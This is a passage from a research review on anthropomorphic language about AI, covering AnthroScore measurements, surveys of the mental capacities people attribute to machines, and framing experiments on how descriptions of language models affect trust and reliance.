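Developers and users often describe the text a reasoning model writes before its answer as the model's thinking. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, objected to treating such text as evidence of human-like reasoning. They discussed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user adds an instruction such as "Think step by step" and the model writes out intermediate steps. This helps models with problems that take several steps. Ibrahim and Cheng attributed the improvement to the training data. They argued that the instruction steers the model towards the kind of text in which people explain solutions, and that continuing such text makes a correct answer more likely.

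They cite a 2022 finding that giving a model examples made of random text fragments could help as much as chain-of-thought prompting. If so, the meaning of the steps cannot fully explain why chain-of-thought prompting helps. They also cite work by Hao and colleagues, who let a model carry its internal numerical state from one step to the next without converting it into words. Researchers had tended to assume that a model must reason in human language, but with this method it does not have to.

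These findings are a better argument against calling the text "thinking" than against saying that the model reasons. If a model can work through a problem in its internal state, it may not be using the written steps to solve it, and it would be a mistake to read them as a transcript. But the word "reasons" fits a system that solves a long problem without writing anything down just as well as one that writes out its steps, since a person who does a sum in her head has still done the sum. The finding about random text also predates much of the training with rewards for correct answers, which Ibrahim and Cheng credit with significant recent advances, so it may not hold for models trained that way.

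Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers rely too heavily on human comparisons and should also explore methods with no human counterpart. They do not want researchers to give up these comparisons, which they say inspired chain-of-thought prompting.

### The case for mental words

McDermott's critics can accept his demand for proof and still defend the vocabulary, because they can define a mental word by what a system can do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, defines functional understanding as, roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Researchers can test for this by changing the tasks, and may find it in one domain and not in another. Lin concludes that current models have substantial functional understanding within bounded domains, but does not credit them with human-like understanding, which Lin associates with a body, continuous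 learning and stable internal states.

A definition of this kind meets McDermott's challenge. Someone who shows that G0034 uses information appropriately across many tasks has shown that it implements some part of understanding. Continuing to call it G0034 would only make the evidence harder to convey.

Reserving mental words for systems that work as people do is also hard to justify. Shanahan himself writes of the "reasoning powers" of theorem provers, which prove theorems quite differently from mathematicians. Milliere and Rathkopf warn against anthropocentric bias in judging language models, and object to dismissing a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. Brooks's argument that language models do not reason is open to this objection, though he could answer that people who hear "reasoning" will expect the human kind and all the abilities that go with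 it. That expectation is a reason to explain the word carefully, but it does not make the word false.

The alternatives to mental words are not neutral either. A journalist who gives up "understands" needs another term, and few editors would accept an arbitrary label such as G0034. Popular substitutes include "autocomplete" and "next-token predictor", which describe how developers train the basic model. Readers can easily conclude that the finished product only completes sentences. As with "understands", they infer a whole range of abilities from a word, but here they expect too little.

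Lin gives two results that would surprise such a reader. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions about the biological literature with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for experts with doctoral-level training who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. The models in both systems still worked by predicting the next piece of text, so an accurate description of that mechanism was a poor guide to what the whole system could do.

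Dismissive phrases can lose their qualifications as they spread, much as Brooks said enthusiastic ones do. According to Lin, "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of large models, covering their scale, the origins of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models string words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. People later used the phrase as a complete account of what language models are.

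Some of this language appears in official rules. Lin quotes policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that describe generative AI systems as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". An editor deciding whether an author may use a system for a particular job needs to know how reliably it does that job, and neither a blanket denial of creative and critical thinking nor a blanket claim of understanding helps much with this.

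A weakness of the functional defence is that readers may never learn the definition. Lin's discussion of "memory" illustrates this. Engineers clearly distinguish between the information stored in a model's weights, the text of the current conversation, and any records the product keeps separately. Yet some users believe that a chatbot learns from everything they type, and others that it retains nothing. A careful definition of "reasoning" in a research paper could have just as little influence on people who see the word in a headline.

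Writers can reduce the risk by naming the tasks along with the ability. For example, "the model solves geometry problems that take several steps" leaves readers much less to guess about how far the ability extends than "the model reasons" does. Lin similarly recommends that anyone reporting a capability specify the tools and settings with which the system showed it.

### Measuring how common the language is

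Both sides of this argument can easily find examples that support them. To estimate how common human-like descriptions are, researchers need a rule for recognising them, and a list of mental words would miss many. Freire and colleagues point out that even "says", in a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", puts the program in the grammatical position of a speaker. They suggest that such grammar may strengthen the impression of an agent, even if it does not create it.

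Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, therefore measured the whole sentence. English speakers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, so if "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", the writer has described the subject rather like a person. The method has three steps:

1. Find a sentence that mentions a technical object, such as a model, system or algorithm, and replace the mention with a blank.
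2. Use RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, to estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill the blank.
3. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns (he, she, him, her) and of the non-human ones (it, its), and compare the two totals.

The score is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

*A* = ln [ *P*(human pronouns) / *P*(non-human pronouns) ].

A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The score of a longer text is the average over its sentences.

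In the lecture slides *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, Cheng gives an example that begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" and adds that they even make things up. It scores 1.9, which means that human pronouns are about 6.7 times as likely as non-human ones. RoBERTa would produce this score if, for instance, it gave human pronouns a total probability of 20% and non-human pronouns 3%, since ln(0.20/0.03) is about 1.9. By contrast, "Our approach delivers forecast improvements over a competitive benchmark" scores −5.5, which means that "it" and "its" are about 245 times as likely as the human pronouns.

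The high-scoring example comes from a writer who was denying that language models think. AnthroScore measures how person-like the phrasing is, whether or not the writer credits the machine with an ability. Critics who warn the public that AI does not really think may therefore raise the scores that others cite as evidence of hype.

To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average. On the 300 sentences drawn at random, their initial agreement was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it rose to 0.87 after they discussed their differences. They also decided not to count "learn" as anthropomorphic when it meant finding patterns in data. Yet "learn" is one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, so their labels and the scores conflict on one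 of the most common words in the field.

### What the counts found

Cheng and colleagues applied the score to the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and to 55,185 abstracts from a computational linguistics archive. Average scores rose over time in both collections. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. Within those papers, the models scored higher than other technical objects but well below people. Among the ten largest fields, scores rose significantly only in machine learning. The overall increase therefore seems to come partly from a change in how machine-learning researchers write and partly from the growing number of machine-learning papers.

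The researchers also scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, from articles that cited these papers. The news items scored higher than the abstracts in all ten of the largest fields, and still did when compared only with the abstracts of the papers they cited. This fits Brooks's account of how a cautious research claim becomes a bold headline. But high-scoring sentences also tended to be shorter and more conversational, as headlines are, so style may explain part of the difference.

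Other results from the study suggest that person-like language is less common than its critics might suppose. Randomly sampled sentences had an average score of −3.28, a score at which "it" and "its" are about 27 times as likely as human pronouns. Scores for news headlines did not increase significantly over the years. Cheng and colleagues also examined fourteen verbs of thinking and feeling, including "know", "think", "believe" and "understand". Only "understand" was significantly more common in high-scoring sentences, while "know", "assume" and "mean" were more common in low-scoring ones. Many of the verbs associated with high scores described actions or effort, such as "fool", "win", "try" and "tackle".

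AnthroScore can therefore rise without an increase in capability terms. For example, a researcher who writes that attackers "fooled" a system makes it sound like a person without saying that it can reason. The study's closest equivalent to a count of capability terms is the frequency of "understand", which appeared 1.7 times as often in papers about language models as in other papers.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless regard their figures as a lower bound. RoBERTa was trained on English text in which people already describe objects in human terms, so it may give familiar anthropomorphic phrasing a low score. But the score also picks up technical uses of "learn" that the researchers would not count, so it is hard to know whether the total is too low or too high.

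Ibrahim and Cheng later used a simpler measure, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence that scores above zero.

| Abstracts | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers that mention a system, network or model | 34% (January 2023) | 40% (December 2024) |
| Papers that mention language models | just over 40% (January 2023) | 48% (December 2024) |
| Computational linguistics papers | 5% (2007) | 11% (2022) |

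All three shares rose, but at the end of 2024 slightly more than half of the abstracts about language models still contained no sentence scoring above zero. A single sentence above zero is enough for an abstract to count, so an abstract that mentions its model more often has more chances to qualify. The trends are more informative than the levels, which seem to depend heavily on how researchers select and process the texts. Computational linguistics had been one of the highest-scoring areas in the earlier study, but here it stood at 11% in 2022, while computer science as a whole stood at 34% in January 2023.

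Within computational linguistics, the shares were highest in research on interpretability (the study of how models work inside), ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest in older subjects such as syntax and semantics. Ibrahim and Cheng take this as a sign that human-like assumptions are especially common in the newer areas. Some of the ethics papers may also discuss human-like qualities to question them, as did the writer who said that language models do not think.

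Lin's 2026 review cites studies that found a shift towards portraying AI as dangerous and human-like after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cheng and colleagues may have found no increase because their headlines end in 2023 and so cover little of this period.

Other researchers have sorted descriptions by kind, and *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such schemes. Ryazanov and colleagues, who studied news websites, distinguished "anthropomorphism of convenience", in which a writer describes a system's behaviour in non-technical terms, from genuine claims that the technology can think and feel. A journalist who writes that a program "struggles" with long documents may only want a short verb, but AnthroScore does not account for that.

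Counts of this kind measure how writers use words, but not how those words affect readers. Someone could read every day that a model "understands" and take it no more literally than the remark that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Measuring the effect on readers requires experiments in which different people read different descriptions of the same system.

### "Super Intelligence"

The name of a whole field can also suggest abilities. Bender (2026) argues that calling protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots "artificial intelligence" makes them look like one technology. If one system did all of these jobs, people would reasonably conclude that it could learn flexibly, but according to Bender, developers built separate systems for them. Her point is sound for chess and protein-folding programs but weaker for language models, since a single model can translate, write code and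 answer questions on many subjects.

Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, reports that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with the much stronger terms "super intelligence" and "SI". The change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents (Free Press Journal, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Trump signed the order after a White House summit with technology executives (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Existing legal definitions did not change, but Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one.

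Trump has defended "superintelligence" as a more accurate term than "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying in early December, "It's not artificial, it's super." AI developers define superintelligence in several ways, but Giella explains that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Federal agencies now have instructions to use it for the software they already have.

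The order reverses McDermott's renaming test by replacing a plainer name with a more impressive one. Signing it didn't change what any system could do, so if people came to expect more of the same software because of the order, the cause would be the name. Someone who takes "super intelligence" literally will expect a system to outdo people at nearly everything, whereas someone told that a system "reasons" has to work out which abilities usually accompany reasoning. Many Americans may ignore the name or treat it as political branding.

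A count of federal web pages would presumably show a steep rise in "super intelligence" after September. The rise would be evidence that officials had followed an instruction, but not that they or the public had come to think more highly of the technology. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, so Americans were reading about the same kinds of software under both names.

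## Surveys of the abilities people attribute to machines together

Researchers can ask people to rate machines on a list of abilities and feelings, then check which ratings correlate. If people who credit a chatbot with reasoning also tend to credit it with honesty or joy, they may be inferring one from the other, but the correlation can have other causes.

### How researchers group ratings

Suppose a hundred people rate the same chatbot on planning, memory, joy and fear. If those who rate its planning above the group's average also tend to rate its memory above average, the two ratings are positively correlated. A list of 20 abilities produces 190 such correlations, too many to take in at once. Researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying scores, called factors, that would reproduce most of the correlations. Each ability has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely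 the two are related. In this example, planning and memory might load highly on one factor, and joy and fear on another. Researchers then name each factor based on the abilities with the highest loadings on it.

Factors depend on which ratings rise and fall together, not on how high the ratings are. If everyone rated the chatbot's planning exactly 50 points above its joy, the two ratings would still correlate perfectly. Researchers also need to look at the average ratings to learn whether people credit a machine with both abilities.

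### One, two or three kinds of mental ability

The best-known study of this kind is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one of 18 mental capacities. The characters included a five-year-old girl, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The 2,399 completed surveys yielded two factors, experience and agency. Experience covered eleven capacities, including hunger, pain, joy and consciousness. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Kismet ranked between a chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency, but close to the dead woman on experience.

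Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, pointed out that the study could not establish that people who credit a machine with thought also credit it with morality but not with joy, although the results seem to show this. Each survey covered a single capacity, so one group ranked the characters on pain and another on joy. The two rankings were similar, but that does not mean that anyone considered pain and joy related.

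Weisman and her co-authors asked each participant about 40 capacities of a single character. In their first study, 205 people rated a robot and 200 rated a beetle. Three factors emerged, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. Body included hunger and pain, heart included guilt, pride and telling right from wrong, and mind included remembering, seeing and making choices. Reasoning had loadings of 0.56 on mind and 0.49 on heart, so people who credited a character with reasoning were somewhat more likely to credit it with a moral sense too. But the analysis combined ratings of robots and beetles, so some of the pattern may come from differences between the two characters rather than disagreements about robots.

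The number of factors depends heavily on the questions researchers ask and the entities they ask about. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022), students rated about 40 entities, from rocks and chairs to adult humans, on a small set of capacities. A single dimension accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation. This is unsurprising with such a range of entities, because people attribute nearly every capacity to an adult and none to a rock. The result does not show that people who disagree about one machine's memory will disagree in the same way about its feelings.

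Studies of robots differ on which abilities morality is grouped with. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, it fell under experience. In the first experiment of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, it formed a third factor with understanding emotions, until the researchers limited the analysis to two factors. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which used ratings of 40 mental capacities, also notes the disagreement over which groupings matter most. These studies give no consistent answer on whether people who think a machine is intelligent also think it is moral.

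The surveys agree more closely about feelings. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate a selection of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. No AI system averaged more than 17 for experience, the capacity to feel, and ChatGPT's score was not reliably different from a rock's. Average agency scores for the AI systems were higher, ranging from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. An adult human averaged 94 for agency.

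Cicero scored high on agency but not on morality. For the moral score, participants judged how wrong it would be for each system to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest, at 55, and Cicero scored much lower. The participants had just read two-sentence descriptions of the systems, and Cicero's mentioned that it could use deceptive strategies. They may have been responding to the roles of a car and a game player as much as to a general idea of how planning relates to morality.

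### Attributed intelligence and taking advice

For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in July and August 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, which the researchers called intelligence (including reasoning, planning, memory and knowing) and experience (including happiness, fear, guilt and hope). The researchers also observed what the participants did.

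Participants rated ChatGPT much higher on intelligence (an average of 59) than on experience, or the capacity to feel (an average of 12). On a separate question about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible answer. The other 57% allowed some possibility that it was conscious, but usually a small one, since the median for the whole sample was 6.

In the other half of the study, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier, and 62% of it was correct. When it contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

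People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among people who gave it similar intelligence ratings, those who attributed more experience to it took its advice somewhat less often. Colombatto and her co-authors suggest that a system with emotions may seem more volatile or biased, and so a worse source of facts. They expect the result could differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion may seem more useful.

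Attributing more consciousness to a machine was not associated with taking more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10, and the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. The first 200 participants gave an unclear result, so the researchers enlarged the sample, but they still could not tell whether the true correlation was slightly negative or zero. Consciousness ratings rose with both intelligence and experience ratings, which were related to advice-taking in opposite directions, so the two relationships may have cancelled out.

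Participants who considered ChatGPT more conscious reported trusting its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but their choices did not show that they were more willing to follow it. A survey that relied on reported trust would have suggested that believing a machine is conscious makes people more willing to follow its advice.

Participants gave ChatGPT much the same intelligence ratings whether they saw the advice before or after rating it, and the ratings did not depend on how accurate the advice had been. This fits the idea that people are slow to revise a generous first estimate, but it is weak evidence because many participants may not have noticed when the advice was wrong. They got only 63% of the questions right on their own.

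### Metaphors for AI

Rating scales make people consider questions that may never have occurred to them, such as whether ChatGPT can feel relief. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people choose their own terms by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like …". They collected twelve months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024, from about a thousand people a month. After removing answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

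| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No reliable change |
| Brain | 10% | No reliable change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |

These metaphors imply very different ranges of ability. Someone who compares AI to a professor who "always has the answer" expects more of it than someone who compares it to a calculator that needs the right input.

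The researchers also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, using the AnthroScore method, and for warmth and competence, by comparing its meaning with lists of words for traits such as friendliness or ability. The share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People who chose more human-like metaphors tended to choose slightly warmer and, if anything, slightly less competent ones. These results suggest that seeing a machine as more human does not always make people think it more capable.

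The fall in competence scores doesn't show that Americans came to think AI was less capable. "Search engine" and "computer" score high on competence because of the words associated with them, while "friend" scores only moderately. A person who switches from "search engine" to "friend" therefore lowers the average, even if she now expects AI to do more. Cheng and colleagues also surveyed different people each month, so they could not track how any individual's views changed.

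More recent surveys used different questions, so their results cannot extend these trends. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), and only 3% named search engines. Ipsos' *Americans' views of generative AI are evolving* reports that the words people choose for works made with AI have moved from "futuristic" and "innovative" in 2023 towards "fake" and "soulless". But someone who finds AI-made pictures soulless may still consider the system that made them highly capable.

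*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 39% agreed that AI "understands me better than most people". The pollsters screened more than 4,000 adults to find these users, so the figures do not describe Americans in general. "Understands" here probably meant something closer to sympathy than to the comprehension that a benchmark is supposed to measure.

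### When one belief changes and the other does not

In the Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues, ratings of the assistant's versatility and intelligence had a correlation of 0.58. This correlation alone does not show that adding visible functions would make an assistant seem more intelligent.

The experiment gave much less support to that conclusion. Showing three functions instead of one raised perceived versatility by 0.40 on a standardised scale, but perceived intelligence by only 0.13. An increase in perceived intelligence of that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and it was no longer statistically significant once Mao and colleagues corrected for testing twelve effects.

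In the researchers' statistical model, each unit of perceived versatility was associated with about 0.6 units of perceived intelligence. If perceived versatility had caused perceived intelligence at that rate, the extra functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.24 (0.40 × 0.6), nearly twice the observed effect. The sample was too small to rule out an effect that large, but the correlation probably overstates how much people infer from seeing more functions.

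The same survey contains the most direct evidence on honesty. Participants rated whether the assistant was honest, was unbiased and had integrity, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with perceived intelligence. People may have inferred honesty from intelligence, since summarising a post about vaccines shows little about a system's honesty. But some of the correlation may come from asking about similar qualities twice, because the intelligence scale also asked whether the assistant was "responsible" or "irresponsible".

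Seeing the assistant as a person correlated more weakly with perceived intelligence (0.38), and most participants did not see it that way. Among people who rated its intelligence the same, those who found it more person-like were more likely to believe it had their interests in mind, but not reliably more likely to consider it honest or capable.

### A general good impression

A correlation between two ratings does not show whether people inferred one from the other, or in which direction. If people who rate an assistant as intelligent also rate it as honest, they may have inferred either trait from the other. They may instead like the assistant and rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect, or they may tend to choose high numbers on any scale.

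A simple model shows how strong a correlation this can produce. Let *G* be a person's general impression of the assistant, and suppose that each rating depends partly on *G* and partly on something unrelated to the other rating:

intelligence rating = 0.7 × *G* + other influences

honesty rating = 0.7 × *G* + different influences.

If all the scores are standardised, the correlation between the two ratings is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is close to the 0.52 that Mao and colleagues found, although nobody in the model infers one quality from the other. Convincing these people that the assistant was more intelligent would not change their view of its honesty unless it also improved their general impression.

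Mao and colleagues acknowledge that such general evaluations, which they did not measure, could have influenced their results. There was already a hint of the problem in the 2007 study, where people better liked both characters with more agency and characters with more experience. When people answer every question in one sitting, as they did in Mao and colleagues' survey, an early impression can affect all of their answers.

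Colombatto and her co-authors found that participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often. Those who rated it as more conscious reported trusting it more, but did not follow its advice more often. A general impression of ChatGPT could explain the link between consciousness ratings and reported trust, since both were questionnaire answers. It cannot easily explain the advice-taking results, because if it governed behaviour too, higher consciousness ratings should also have gone with more advice-taking. The link between attributed intelligence and advice-taking seems more likely to reflect a specific belief about what ChatGPT knows, though people already used to relying on it may also have come to rate it as more intelligent.

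To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one belief and see whether the other changes. A correlation between the two ratings can't show which belief has the stronger effect on the other. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) randomly varied whether an AI was described as able to feel, able to govern itself, both or neither. Describing it as able to feel made people think it more autonomous. Describing it as able to govern itself had a weaker effect on how able to feel people thought it was.

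## Experiments that change how an AI system is described

Researchers can test the critics' claim that mental words mislead the public by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of a system. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from the description or from chance. The description people receive before they judge or use a system is called the framing. Some experiments change a noun or a set of verbs in the framing, while others change what people learn about the system's abilities.

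### Nouns and verbs

Langer and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, varied the term used for a decision-making system, comparing "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program", among others. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how people saw the system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

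None of these terms is a mental verb, but each may suggest a different kind of machine. Someone who reads "computer program" may picture fixed rules written by a programmer, while someone who reads "artificial intelligence" may picture a machine that learns. Their ratings could then differ because they have different systems in mind. Federal web pages now say "super intelligence", which could likewise lead readers to picture a different kind of system.

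Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found that human-like wording made less difference when they tested it on 954 people in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and described each product in a plain pitch and a human-like one, both under 80 words. Depending on the product, the human-like pitch used words for thinking ("know", "believe", "decide"), for acting independently ("monitor", "choose"), for biology ("neurons") or for conversation ("tell"). Each participant saw one product of a pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, and had to choose between them. Some chose which one they would trust more for their own use, some chose which would give its users better output, and some answered both questions.

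Across two studies, participants who were thinking of their own use chose the human-like version 2,544 times and the plain version 2,441 times, a human-like share of 51%. The share was also 51% on the question about better output. A share of 50% would mean that the wording made no difference. On average, then, a product won about 51% of the time when it had the human-like pitch and its rival had the plain one, and about 49% when the pitches were swapped, a difference of about two percentage points. If all the choices are treated as independent, the true difference is probably between −1 and +5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect on trust, but not a small one.

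In two studies by Inie and colleagues, people's preference for human-like descriptions seems to have depended more on the product than on the use of words for thinking. In the first study, they used these words for recommender systems and personal assistants, and people choosing for their own use picked the human-like versions 56.5% of the time. In the second study, they used the same words for tutoring and shopping apps, and the human-like share was 49.8%. They now described the recommenders and assistants with words for independent action, and people again preferred the human-like versions of those products.

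Many of the participants who explained their choices had considered the task and what could go wrong. One would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Another expected a skin-checking app to be more accurate because it compares photographs, although comparing photographs does not guarantee accuracy. This participant inferred how well the app would perform from its task, without relying on a mental verb. Others distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm, so a choice in this experiment does not always indicate trust.

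### Articles in two versions

A short pitch may contain too little human-like language to affect readers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read. Their final sample was 815 American adults, none of whom had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Most read three articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each set of articles had a human-like version and a plain version. For the plain version, the researchers replaced verbs normally used for people, or rewrote sentences to describe people using the system instead of the system acting by itself.

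| Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| The models "could not reason through new ones" (new sums) | The models "did not output correct answers for new cases" |
| The models "spend more time thinking before they respond" | The models "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" |

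Participants answered questions before and after reading, which gave 13 measures. These covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. To check whether one reading session could change answers at all, a fifth group of 97 people read unaltered articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons.

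Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent as well as evidence that it is present:

BF₀₁ = *P*(data | wording has no effect) / *P*(data | wording has an effect).

A value of 5 means the observed answers were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. The researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

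When the articles on both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with values from 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. Readers of both versions of the language-model articles became more positive about whether AI is good for society, by the same 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Those who read the human-like articles about language models did not pick up more human-like language than those who read the plain ones.

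The articles about danger lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The researchers tested only the change within this group, and they asked different questions about safety testing before and after. But the different questions cannot explain the fall in confidence, because the other four groups answered the same questions and their averages rose slightly on both measures.

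This check is less reassuring for the other 11 measures. Even the alarming articles did not clearly change people's predictions about doctors and teachers. If human-like wording doesn't change those predictions either, the wording may have no effect, or hardly any text may be able to change people's minds on the question in one session.

The evidence is also weaker for language models alone, where seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed that the effect δ follows a normal distribution around zero,

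δ ~ *N*(0, τ²),

and set τ at one-eighth of the scale's width, which is half a point on a five-point scale. They also tried half that value. Only two of the 13 measures for language models then still reached 3. The study is good evidence against large effects of wording on these opinions, but it says much less about small ones.

The result closest to an effect came from a question about teachers. Among readers who gave a definite answer, the share who expected AI to be at least as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years rose from 30% to 34% for those given articles that described language models in human-like terms, and fell by about one percentage point for those given the plain version. The Bayes factor only slightly favoured an effect, and with 13 measures, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

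### A video about companions

Hou and colleagues tried to keep the articles' content constant and change only the language. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* describes an experiment that also changed the content. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long.

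The "machine" video explained that a language model repeatedly predicts the next word and showed how it might complete a sentence about a favourite summer activity. The "tool" video described uses such as summarising text and gave tips on writing instructions. The "companion" video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you" and called these models "social and intelligent beings". It showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box labelled "LLM".

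All participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Both averages are low because the list included bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, which almost nobody attributed to a language model. The videos didn't change the ratings of bodily capacities, but the companion group gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62).

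The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities. When the researchers excluded those five, the companion group still gave higher ratings, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the narrator told them. No other experiment here comes closer to showing that people who hear about some abilities infer others. But many of the remaining capacities may have been similar to the ones in the video, and someone who has just heard that a model cares about its users needs to infer little to credit it with another feeling.

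A viewer who gives a higher rating also hasn't predicted what the model will do in a particular case. For example, if she raises her rating for remembering things from 4 to 5, she hasn't said whether the model will recall a name from last week's conversation.

People who watched the machine or tool video did not give lower ratings than people who saw no video, so explaining next-word prediction does not always make language models seem less capable. The machine video also praised the models' influence and the variety of their answers, which may have kept its viewers' ratings from being lower.

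Companion viewers attributed more mental capacities to language models than tool viewers did, but reported less trust in the models' results. They rated their trust at 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 for tool viewers.

Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, using replies from a fictitious language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies so that half gave the wrong answer and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but participants in every group agreed with Theta about equally often, with 77% agreement after the companion video and 76% after no video.

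The machine video made a difference in one situation, when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched the video then agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Explaining how the models work may therefore help people notice when an answer contradicts itself, even if it does not change their general opinion of what the models can do.

In the ChatGPT survey, people who rated the model as more intelligent took its advice more often. The companion video, however, raised ratings of cognitive capacities by half a point without a detectable rise in reliance. Perhaps such ratings do not cause people to rely on a model, or perhaps the increase was too small to produce a detectable change in their choices.

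### The same model with a better or worse label

People are more likely to have seen a language model's version number or rank than to have been introduced to it by a video about companionship. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 American participants a web page introducing the model they were about to use. The page listed the model's name and release year, its scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with others in its family. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and three generations of Anthropic's Claude.

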